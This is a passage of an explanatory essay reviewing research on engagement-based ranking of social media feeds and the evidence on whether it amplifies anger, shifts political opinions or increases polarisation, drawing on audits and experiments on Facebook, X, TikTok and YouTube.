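If comments and shares have equal weight, the angry post ranks above the photo once that weight is more than one and a third times the weight of a like. A company could easily choose such a modest weight for innocent reasons, since writing a comment takes more effort than tapping a heart and seems to show greater interest.

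Narayanan reports that users engage with fewer than 1 per cent of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5 per cent on TikTok. Predictions about whether one person will engage with one post are therefore often wrong, but they are much more accurate in aggregate, which is enough to shift what millions of people see.

### What Facebook, X and TikTok are known to do

Facebook adopted a formula of this kind in 2018 and called the result "meaningful social interactions". It said the change would favour friends and family over brands and the media. Narayanan reconstructed the formula from the company's descriptions and from documents that Frances Haugen leaked. The formula added up the weighted probabilities of each interaction and adjusted the total for how close the user was to the person posting. A reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. By 2019 Facebook had realised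 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material.

In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 but kept the weight of a comment high. In the invented example, cutting the share weight from 30 to 1.5 still leaves the angry post ahead, 0.67 to 0.26, because its comments alone are enough to give it the higher score. Narayanan suspects that the real change also helped posts that provoked comments, though the leaked documents do not show whether it did. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that Facebook went further for political posts in 2021 and stopped giving any weight to predicted comments and shares.

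X has published more of its system than its rivals. The code it released in 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. It weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, as Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. On 20 January 2026 the platform released a new version built on the technology behind Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk promised to repeat the release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

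The new model is more sophisticated but follows similar logic. According to xAI's *x algorithm*, the description that accompanies the May 2026 code, the system draws candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from a search of the rest of the platform. A single model predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways, and the post's final score is again a weighted combination of those predictions. Outsiders still can't fully check how the live feed behaves. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* expresses doubt that releasing part of the code would bring clarity, partly because it was unclear what role Grok plays in choosing posts.

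Meta's *Ranking and content* gives a more general account of Facebook's feed. It says the order of posts from a user's own connections depends mainly on signals about what the user wants to see and on personalised models that turn those signals into predictions. Users can press "Show more" or "Show less" to temporarily raise or lower the score of similar posts, and a separate tab offers posts in reverse chronological order. The page describes the kinds of signal but not their weights, so its description could fit either column of the example above.

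Less is known about TikTok. As of 2023, Narayanan judged that it combined likes, comments and playing time much as other platforms did, with a strong bonus for videos that people watch to the end. That bonus might explain why clips of under 15 seconds still dominated after TikTok allowed longer ones. TikTok also relies much less on who a person follows, so the predictions matter more there than on a platform where users build most of the feed themselves.

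### Signals that platforms use to keep people for longer

Platforms combine engagement with other signals when they rank content. Cunningham and colleagues wrote up a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven major platforms. The participants agreed that ranking by predicted engagement makes people spend more time on a platform and return more often than chronological ranking does. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed for three months in 2020, those users spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram. But the workshop participants thought platforms could retain more users by adding other signals to predicted engagement.

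One such signal is a score for a post's quality, given by paid raters or by software trained on their judgements. YouTube once demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-like. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but had recovered and begun to rise by three months. Facebook ran roughly the reverse test, removing several quality terms from the formula for a random group of users. Their activity rose in the first month, but after two years it was lower than other users'. A company that judged these changes by a two-week trial would have made the wrong choice both times.

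Surveys about single posts are another signal. A platform might ask a small sample of users whether a post was worth their time, then train a model to predict everyone else's answers. These predictions can enter the formula just as the probability of a like does. But they are rough, and one platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Results have since improved. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey measure of long-term value that predicted next-day return better than engagement did. Adding this measure to the final ranking stage of a social media platform raised engagement, retention and content quality in a 14-day trial.

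People who have worked on these systems disagree about how much such signals change a company's priorities. A group with two decades of experience in and around large platforms argued in Lawfare that a company has to care about more than engagement if it wants to last. The Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that employees' performance targets are often closely tied to engagement metrics. Both can be true, since an executive may worry about the next five years while an engineer needs results this quarter. Even the long-term signals mostly serve retention, and people may return to an app out of habit as well as because they value it.

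The extra signals also complicate any comparison with a chronological feed. Cunningham and colleagues report that the chronological feeds of 2020 increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. But the normal feed included quality scores, and the chronological feed lost at least some of them, so this doesn't mean that engagement ranking favours reliable sources.

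### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what engagement ranking selects. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, while covering the page so they could not read it. The researchers also collected, at the same moment, the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the participant followed.

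Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order. They rated the author's emotions and their own. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged which way it leaned, whether it expressed hostility to the other side, and how it made them feel about the left and the right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. People could take part up to four times, and Milli, Carroll and colleagues report 1,730 completed surveys in their 2023 preprint. On average, only 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both feeds.

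The table shows the effect of the engagement feed relative to the chronological one, in standard deviations of participants' average ratings of their chronological feeds.

| Outcome | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
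| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

One of the hypotheses the researchers had published in advance was wrong. They expected the engagement feed to leave readers happier and less angry, since a company that wants people to return should try to please them. Readers did feel a little happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, and its labels for their content broadly matched the participants'.

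The researchers scored every non-political tweet as zero for partisanship and hostility, so those averages would rise if the algorithm simply picked more political tweets, even if those tweets were no more partisan or hostile than usual. The result for anger does not have this weakness, because the effect was even larger among political tweets alone.

On Twitter in 2023, users slightly preferred the engagement feed overall and disliked only its choice of political tweets. Many supporters of the comparison with lead or tobacco assume that people are getting something they would not choose, which was true here only of the political tweets.

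Milli and colleagues also tested a different objective. They took the 20 or so tweets each participant had rated and built a new feed from the ten the participant most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's own selection, partly because it was more one-sided. Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets from the other side. Nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as in Twitter's selection.

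Participants could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no" about each tweet, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without political hostility instead of at random, they greatly reduced the hostile content without showing people more from their own side. They had only about 20 tweets per person to rank, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm, and the results might be better or worse on a platform with millions of tweets to choose from.

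The audit has other limits. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They judged every tweet in turn, whereas people normally scroll past most of them. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that it first showed them. Most importantly, the audit measured only what people saw and how they felt straight afterwards, so longer experiments are needed to find out whether those feelings last.

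Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap on X in September and October 2024, after the platform had changed owner and name. They asked 715 American users which values mattered to them, such as tradition, caring or independence, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from accounts those users followed. The posts matched the users' values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04, and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

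Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but they also replied to things that did not, and X weights replies heavily. A Democrat who argues with a conservative post may therefore receive more conservative posts. This explanation fits the invented example, where comments lifted the angry post. However, it rests on only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and only about 7 per cent of those actions were replies. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs to be tested in an experiment.

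### How the ranking feeds on itself

An audit takes the supply of posts and each post's popularity as given, but on a real platform both depend partly on the ranking. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) developed a mathematical theory of this feedback loop in *Ranking for Engagement*, and two of them joined the team that tested such a loop on people. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) models users who click on one of ten news articles and may then like or share it. Each click adds 1 to the article's popularity, and a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η. The most popular articles rise to the top of the list for the next reader.

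A second setting, λ, controls how far the list is personalised. When λ is 0, everyone's clicks count equally and everyone sees the same list. When λ is 1, left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers each have their own list, unaffected by what the other two groups do.

The team first measured how people behave when articles appear in random order. The 432 participants were about 9 per cent more likely to click on an article than on an equivalent one placed just below it. They also preferred articles that matched their politics. After clicking, about half of those on the far left and far right said they would like or share the article, compared with 30 to 40 per cent of moderates and centrists. This gives the most extreme readers extra influence over the ranking wherever likes and shares count for more than clicks.

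In the main experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed as others clicked. Some saw a neutral list, and the rest saw a fully personalised one that heavily rewarded likes and shares. Centrist articles averaged position 2.4 in the neutral list. In the engagement version they fell to 3.9 for left-wing readers and 5.5 for right-wing readers, while far-right articles rose from 7.7 to 3.2 on the right-wing list. Left-wing and right-wing readers each clicked about 20 per cent more on extreme articles from their own side.

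The experiment shows that a ranking can push moderate readers towards extreme material without anyone intending it. It is less informative about how large the effect is. The value η = 100 makes a click followed by a like or share worth 101 plain clicks, and every article was about a divisive subject such as immigration or vaccination. The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for engagement together, so only the simulations could separate their effects, and in the simulations personalisation had the stronger effect. The team also ran only three separate lists for each topic and setting, too few for a statistical test that treats each list as a single observation. The "polarization" in the title is the gap between what left and right click on, not how warmly they feel about each other.

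The participants could choose between articles but not write them. On a real platform, people who want an audience learn what does well and produce more of it. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden found in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) that posts about political opponents were much more likely to be shared, and warned that this gives people a perverse incentive to write divisive posts. Cunningham and colleagues report that posts about opponents get about twice as many shares as posts about the author's own side.

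Creators seem to respond to how feeds rank content. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, and misleading or sexualised thumbnail images became common. Narayanan quotes a former social media producer who said the strategy at Fox News was to "intentionally post content that would be divisive" to attract comments. In 2019 Facebook found that people in Kosovo and Macedonia were running many of the most popular American pages for Black, Christian and Native American users, mainly by copying posts that had already done well. They had no evident stake in American arguments and were posting what the formula ranked highly.

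The rewards are also very uneven, which strengthens the incentive. On TikTok, an account's most viewed video is on average 64 times as popular as its median video, according to research that Narayanan cites. A creator who can't predict which post will succeed has good reason to make many and to imitate recent viral posts. But ranking is not the only cause. Rathje and colleagues measured sharing, which could also spread angry posts on a purely chronological platform. Newspapers also printed provocative headlines long before ranked feeds existed.

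### Whether engagement stands in for what users value

In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), the software engineers Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon argued against engagement as an objective. They said platforms apply one of the most powerful optimisation processes in the world to clicks, time spent and daily users. Companies choose these metrics because they are easy to measure and improve, although they are only weakly related to what users care about. The harder a system optimises for a poor proxy, the further the result may drift from the real goal. Vendrov and Nixon wanted recommendations to reflect what people would choose with more information and more time to think. They suggested, for instance, letting users tell the system in plain language that they hoped to get fit or see more of their friends.

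They also tried to estimate the benefit of improving recommendations. Facebook, YouTube and Netflix users together spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on those services, or 100 million years of human time each year. If better recommendations made that time 1 per cent better, the gain would equal a million years of healthy life annually. The 1 per cent was a guess, and Vendrov admitted having very little confidence in the figures.

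The essay also blamed recommendation systems for addiction, damaged relationships, reduced mental capacity and political radicalisation. Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, checked the four sources behind this claim and was not persuaded. Two were news articles, the third was a study of what people believed about Facebook's algorithm, and the fourth was about phones in general, so any harm it described could just as well have come from email. Shah was unsure whether recommendation systems caused a major problem. He added that without a specific problem to fix, nobody could be sure that a change would do more good than harm.

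Vendrov agreed that the evidence of particular harms was weak and speculative, and said so in a note he added to the essay in October 2021. He maintained that the main argument did not depend on that evidence, partly because the argument was about learning how to align more powerful AI in future, and partly because ranking by people's considered judgement should be an improvement even if nothing was badly wrong. Shah replied that this could backfire. For example, people might use a plain-language interface to look for proof that their opponents were terrible, and become more polarised.

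An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommendations said in the same discussion that people say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch true crime. If a service recommended the documentaries and more people cancelled their subscriptions, it would be hard to tell which choice reflected what they really wanted.

Milli's audit has since supplied some of the missing evidence, and it partly supports both sides. It confirmed Vendrov and Nixon's argument that what people engage with differs from what they say they want, at least for political tweets. It also supported some of Shah's caution, because a feed built from stated preferences kept the attacks on opponents and removed the opponents' own posts. But ranking a feed by a poor measure of what people want does not necessarily harm them.

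### What the ingredient would be

The best candidate for the harmful ingredient in a feed is its objective, meaning which predicted actions count towards a post's score and how much each one counts. Ranking itself cannot be the ingredient, because every feed has to put its posts in some order. Newest first is also a ranking rule, and it favours people who post often. Narayanan notes that accounts which are already popular keep their advantage under it. Using software to predict what people will do cannot be the ingredient either, since platforms predict survey answers with much the same methods.

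Predicted engagement can in principle be removed from a feed's ranking. Facebook showed this when it stopped counting predicted comments and shares for political posts but continued to rank them. A team at Northwestern University (2026) compared an engagement ranking with a chronological feed and a third ranking that demoted toxic posts and the most prolific posters. The third feed reduced users' exposure to toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before.

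Removing the engagement objective is therefore different from returning to a chronological feed. A user of X who switches to a chronological feed of followed accounts loses the engagement weights, but also loses recommended posts from strangers and perhaps some of the quality filters. Any of these changes could explain why the user then feels better or worse. Most of the large experiments have used a chronological feed for comparison, so they test the combined effect of these changes.

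The objective is also less clearly defined than tetraethyl lead. Refiners added a known compound in known amounts, whereas a ranking formula can have hundreds of terms, and a platform can change their weights in an afternoon. The objective also affects what gets posted, because some people have spent years learning to write for it. If a platform changes the objective for a few thousand volunteers, they will still be choosing from posts that other people wrote to rank well under the old one.

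## Whether engagement ranking makes people more polarised

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter and found that engagement ranking showed people angrier and more hostile political posts than a chronological feed would have. This does not prove that the ranking made readers dislike their opponents more, because many already disliked them and readers also heard about politics elsewhere. To test that, researchers have to change people's feeds and question them afterwards. They have run several large experiments of this kind since 2020. Some switched the ranking off, one also switched it on, and others changed how it ordered posts.

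### Switching the ranking off

Before the 2020 American election, Meta agreed to let outside academics work with its researchers on experiments inside Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best known of these experiments, in which researchers gave a random selection of consenting users a chronological feed for three months and left the others on the normal feed.

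The researchers had predicted that the chronological feed would reduce both affective polarisation and the distance between the two sides' opinions. It had no detectable effect on either, or on political knowledge or turnout. They wrote that their findings "rule out even modest effects" (quoted in Reason, 2023).

The change to the feed was large enough to notice. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that uncivil posts on Facebook fell by 43 per cent, from about 3 per cent of the normal feed. But political posts, which made up 13.5 per cent of the normal feed, rose by 15 per cent, and content from untrustworthy sources also increased. These changes may have offset each other, so a reader who saw fewer uncivil posts but more political and untrustworthy content could end up no more or less hostile,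 even if each change had some effect.

Companion experiments changed one thing at a time. One removed every reshared post from some users' Facebook feeds, since resharing is how posts go viral. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that these users saw less political news and more content from ideologically moderate sources, but neither their polarisation nor their support for political violence changed detectably. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that removed political advertisements for six weeks from random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. It also found no effect on polarisation.

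Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the idea of the echo chamber, in which people mostly hear from those who agree with them. For three months they demoted posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. The analysis covered 23,377 people. Those with the altered feed saw an average of 92 posts a day from like-minded sources, compared with 143 for those with the normal feed. Most of the replacement posts came from politically mixed sources, and fewer came from the other side. People also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

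Nyhan and colleagues measured eight political attitudes, including affective polarisation, and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 SD on any of them. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. One likely reason is that only about 7 per cent of the posts in the median Facebook user's feed were about politics or social issues, and a similar share were news.

### How much the null results prove

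Together, these experiments make it unlikely that a few months of Facebook's ranking had a large direct effect on the average American adult in 2020. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of all the years of ranking before that. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* puts the effects of the ranking changes on affective polarisation at less than 0.03 SD over about six weeks, compared with a national increase of 1.1 SD. It concludes that the experiments were too small to test whether social media had contributed substantially to that increase, although it gives other reasons to doubt the theory.

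If ranking increased polarisation by 0.03 SD every six weeks and the increases accumulated, they would reach 1.1 SD in under five years. Real effects almost certainly don't accumulate so neatly, because people get used to what they see and forget it. But an experiment that can barely detect 0.03 SD cannot show whether an effect fades or builds up slowly.

People in the chronological group were also still exposed to engagement ranking. Iyer reports that they spent more time on other platforms, including an extra 2.2 hours on TikTok and 5.6 hours on YouTube over the whole study. Most of their friends on Facebook and Instagram still had the normal feed, so ranking continued to influence what those friends read and shared.

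Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee, objected to the timing of the research. In an interview reported by Stars and Stripes (2023), she argued that by autumn 2020 thousands of users had already joined very large groups whose posts would fill even a chronological feed. In their own experiment, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content but, for ethical reasons, did not increase it. They accept that increasing it might raise polarisation more than reducing it lowers it.

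Meta's part in the research is also disputed. The company could not block publication, and the outside academics took no money from it. Michael Wagner, the professor the project asked to evaluate it independently, called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent", but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

In a 2024 letter to the journal *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues added that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking during the study, in ways that curbed misinformation. This affects what the chronological feed was being compared with, although the randomisation remains valid because both groups were using the platforms in the same weeks. If the normal feed carried unusually little misinformation that autumn, the experiment could have missed harm done by the usual ranking, and the chronological feed would have looked worse on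 untrustworthy sources by comparison. The null result still holds for the feed people had that autumn, but it is less informative about the feed in other years.

### Switching the ranking on

A later experiment on X addressed Haugen's objection more directly, because some participants had been using a chronological feed before it began. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited American users in the summer of 2023, when X let people choose between an algorithmic "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. About three-quarters of participants were using the algorithmic feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks, without needing X's cooperation. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

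This design contains two experiments. The first compares people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm with those who stayed on the chronological feed. The second compares people who started on the algorithm and switched it off with those who kept it. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, and asterisks mark the statistically significant ones.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
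|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All policy and news opinions combined | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching on the algorithm moved opinions on current issues to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. For example, about 33 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 41 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm. Neither switch affected how people felt about the two parties.

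Part of the explanation is what the algorithm showed people. Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen in each feed. News organisations supplied 27 per cent of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11 per cent in the algorithmic one, while political activists' share was higher in the algorithmic feed, at 27 per cent compared with about 22. Conservative posts gained more from the algorithm than liberal ones did. Liberal posts were still more common in both feeds, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

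The rest of the explanation is that people who switched to the algorithm came across conservative activists and began to follow some of them. Posts from these activists would keep appearing even if the user later switched back to the chronological feed. At the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Among those who started on the algorithm, switching it off made no significant difference to whom they followed.

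When researchers switch off a ranking that people have used for years, a null result is weak evidence that introducing it did no harm, because people keep the list of accounts it helped to build. By 2020, Facebook users had already chosen their friends, pages and groups, partly from what the ranking had shown them. A similar trial of leaded petrol would have had the same problem, because moving adults away from busy roads for three months would not have restored the IQ points they lost as children.

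The X experiment gives supporters of the petrol comparison only limited encouragement. It weakens the Meta results on political opinions in general, but is consistent with them on affective polarisation, where the effect was close to zero even when the algorithm was switched on. Seven weeks may be too short to change feelings about the parties, which are more stable than opinions about the week's news. That possibility justifies further research, but it isn't evidence of an effect.

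The test of switching the algorithm on is also the smaller part of the study. It included 1,206 people, and the true effect on their opinions could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations. The evidence about whom they followed comes from only 556 of them. All 1,206 had chosen the chronological feed, which was not the default, and they were on average slightly older and better educated than the other participants. Reweighting the sample to remove such differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that people who want more control over their feed may also react differently to losing it. They also acknowledge that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling researchers.

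It is also unclear how much of the shift to the right came from engagement ranking itself. The average post in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as one in the chronological feed, so the algorithm was clearly favouring popular posts. In comments collected by Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi interpreted the shift as a by-product of ranking for attention when the most engaging political posts happened to be conservative. On this view, the same formula could push people to the left in another country. But Gauthier and colleagues also think the effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, and their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

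### Rewriting the ranking

Switching between two existing feeds changes many things at once. Other researchers have instead used browser extensions, which can rearrange a feed before it reaches the user's screen, to change the ranking in one chosen respect. Piccardi and colleagues did this on X in a study published in *Science* in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, they altered the feeds of 1,256 American users. Affective polarisation fell when the extension lowered posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and rose when it raised them. After ten days, the change was about two degrees on the feeling thermometer.

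This is the clearest evidence that the order of posts can change how people feel about their opponents. The effect appeared in both directions, which is hard to attribute to chance or to participants guessing what the researchers wanted. But the experiment varied the amount of hostile material, not the engagement objective. Blaming engagement ranking also requires evidence that it shows people more of this material than another ranking would. Milli's audit found that it did on Twitter in 2023. The two findings fit together well, but nobody measured both in the same people. In the X experiment, the algorithm promoted activists for seven weeks without changing affective polarisation, which suggests that engagement ranking may have little effect on it in practice.

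The largest test of rewritten rankings is a competition that invited researchers to submit better algorithms. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested three of the entries and two designs of their own on Facebook, X and Reddit. A browser extension altered the feeds of five treatment groups from September or October 2024 until early 2025, which included the American presidential election. The study had 9,386 participants, including a control group. Its main measure was an index combining the feeling thermometer with how comfortable people were having friends from each party.

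| Ranking | What it did | Effect on the polarisation index (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning | −0.015 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations about Democrats or Republicans | −0.020 |
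| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both sides were likely to value | −0.011 |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044* |

All five estimates show less polarisation, but only the two with asterisks are statistically significant. Stray and colleagues had planned in advance to pool the five, which gave a reduction of 0.027 SD. The gap on the feeling thermometer shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from a typical 40.

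The result in degrees is less certain than the result for the index. Its margin of error runs from a reduction of three degrees to no change, so it is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Also, only 3,739 of the roughly 17,000 people who installed the extension answered the last survey. People dropped out of the treatment and control groups at similar rates, which makes it less likely that the dropouts created the result.

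However, participants had little exposure to the change. The extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, and participants averaged about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites through the browser. Any effect from so little exposure is fairly impressive, and the same change on phones might have a larger one. It might also annoy people more, since participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that received news or posts that challenged stereotypes.

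Two of these rankings only reordered posts the platform had already selected, so they came closest to testing the effect of the platform's own ranking alone. The other three added new posts. If adding news from reliable outlets makes people less hostile, that doesn't show that the platform's ranking had made them more hostile.

### Comparing the effects with the long-run rise

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the trend in the United States, where affective polarisation has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades. On that basis, their rankings reversed two and a half years of the increase, and the 2.1 degrees they give for Piccardi's experiment would be three and a half years. Such comparisons can mislead, although they make a small number easier to grasp.

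Expressing an effect in years makes it look larger when the trend is slow. If American polarisation had risen by only 0.1 degrees a year, the same 1.5-degree effect would have "reversed" fifteen years of it, although the problem would have been much milder. It may be better to compare the effect with the whole increase. Four decades at 0.6 degrees a year comes to 24 degrees, and 1.5 degrees is about 6 per cent of that. The estimate is also uncertain, as the margin of error in the challenge runs from zero to five years' worth of the increase.

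The comparison also doesn't show that feeds caused the increase, because a ranking that promotes calm conversation could reduce hostility that came entirely from elsewhere. Much of the four decades had passed before engagement ranking existed.

Neither experiment shows that the benefit would grow each year. If a platform adopted one of these rankings, polarisation might fall once, by 1.5 degrees, and then continue its old trend from a slightly lower level. Stray and colleagues argue that the effect would be sustainable because six months was long enough for users to settle into the new feeds, but if the effect has settled, it has also stopped growing.

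Other ways of reducing partisan hostility often have larger effects. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which the average intervention reduced the gap by 5.4 degrees. Most were brief, one-off exercises, and the reviewers questioned whether they had lasting effects or could reach many people. A change to a feed can run indefinitely for every user, so even a small effect could add up.

### Slanted recommendations on YouTube

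Many public fears about algorithms concern YouTube, where critics say people start with an ordinary political video and end up with an extreme one. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this on an imitation of the site, in four experiments with 8,883 people. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, for up to five videos in all. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just seen, and for the others, two did.

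The slanted recommendations made liberals' viewing choices 6 percentage points more liberal and conservatives' 12 points more conservative, but barely changed their opinions. Conservatives and some moderates in one of the studies became slightly more conservative about the minimum wage, by 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and almost all the other effects on attitudes were indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose the videos themselves and showed some people a sequence of increasingly extreme ones. Overall, Liu and colleagues found no substantial polarising effect.

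The experiment could detect persuasion by the videos, since moderates who began with a conservative video ended up with somewhat different opinions from those who began with a liberal one. The mix of recommendations made much less difference, perhaps because going from two matching options to three still leaves people plenty of choice.

The average session lasted 23 minutes, so these results are stronger evidence against quick, widespread conversion than against slow conversion. They also provide little evidence about the small number of people who may be unusually susceptible. YouTube had changed its recommendations by 2019, before the researchers collected their data. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by making the slant stronger than on the real site, but YouTube's 2016 recommendations could have differed in other ways.

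### Hostility, opinions and violence

The claim that feeds "polarise" a country can mean any of three things, and the experimental results differ for each. The first is affective polarisation, or hostility between parties. Researchers can shift it by a degree or two when they change how much hostile or constructive material people see, but they have not detected any change when they switch a platform's own ranking on or off.

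X's algorithm shifted opinion to one side, which is different from polarising it. If everyone became more conservative by the same amount, the country's politics would change but the parties would remain the same distance apart. The result on X may have been in between, because the shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. That would widen the gap in opinions about Trump and Ukraine, even though neither side came to dislike the other more. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

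Support for violence is the most alarming of the three outcomes, and the one with the least evidence that ranking affects it. Removing reshared posts did not detectably change it in 2020. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge measured it with questions about whether threats and force against opponents were ever justified, and the estimated effect was a statistically insignificant increase of 0.02 SD. The new rankings also did not change people's beliefs about how far the other side supported violence. Researchers disagree about whether disliking the other party leads to violence at all, so a fall of a degree or two on the feeling thermometer cannot be taken as evidence that violence has become less likely.

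Surveys are badly suited to testing whether ranking leads to political violence, because so few people commit it that their answers barely affect an average. An algorithm could push ten people in a million towards an attack without measurably changing the results of these studies. The participants were also American volunteers, and in one of the Meta studies only 1.3 per cent of those who saw the invitation agreed to take part. The studies would not show what ranking did in Myanmar or during a riot.

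### What reaches everyone at once

An experiment that switches off engagement ranking for some volunteers and not others can't detect effects that reach both groups equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ranking makes a person one degree more hostile through the posts it shows them. It adds another three degrees by rewarding politicians and journalists for sounding angrier, which people then hear on television whether or not they use the platform. The total effect is four degrees, but the experiment would measure only one, because volunteers without ranking still hear the angrier politicians and journalists. If the posts had no effect, the experiment would measure zero and miss the other three degrees.

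This matters most for the comparison with leaded petrol, because X could plausibly harm people who don't use it. Only about 21 per cent of American adults say they use X, according to Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain. But many politicians and journalists do, and they carry arguments from it into parliaments and news reports. If the algorithm changes what they think the public cares about, it could affect people who have never opened the app.

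Ordinary users also influence each other's feeds. Stray and colleagues cite related experiments in which less polarised people liked and shared less polarising material, so a calmer feed for one person should make their friends' feeds slightly calmer. Creators, too, would have reason to write differently if every feed rewarded something other than outrage. Neither process has much chance to start in a trial that changes feeds for a few thousand people scattered across the country. Stray and colleagues therefore expect that changing a platform's ranking for everyone would reduce polarisation more.

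That expectation is reasonable but remains a prediction. Politicians attacked one another to get attention long before ranked feeds, and many would keep doing so on cable television if X stopped rewarding them. A calmer feed could also make some things worse, for instance by driving the angriest users to a platform with fewer restraints. To measure these effects, researchers would need to change the ranking for whole towns or countries and compare them with places that kept the old one, which they could hardly do without a platform's cooperation.

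## Whether feeds make people less happy or less healthy

Facebook began at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to one American college after another before admitting the general public in September 2006. Students joined in large numbers as soon as their college gained access, so economists could compare colleges that had Facebook with colleges that did not yet have it.

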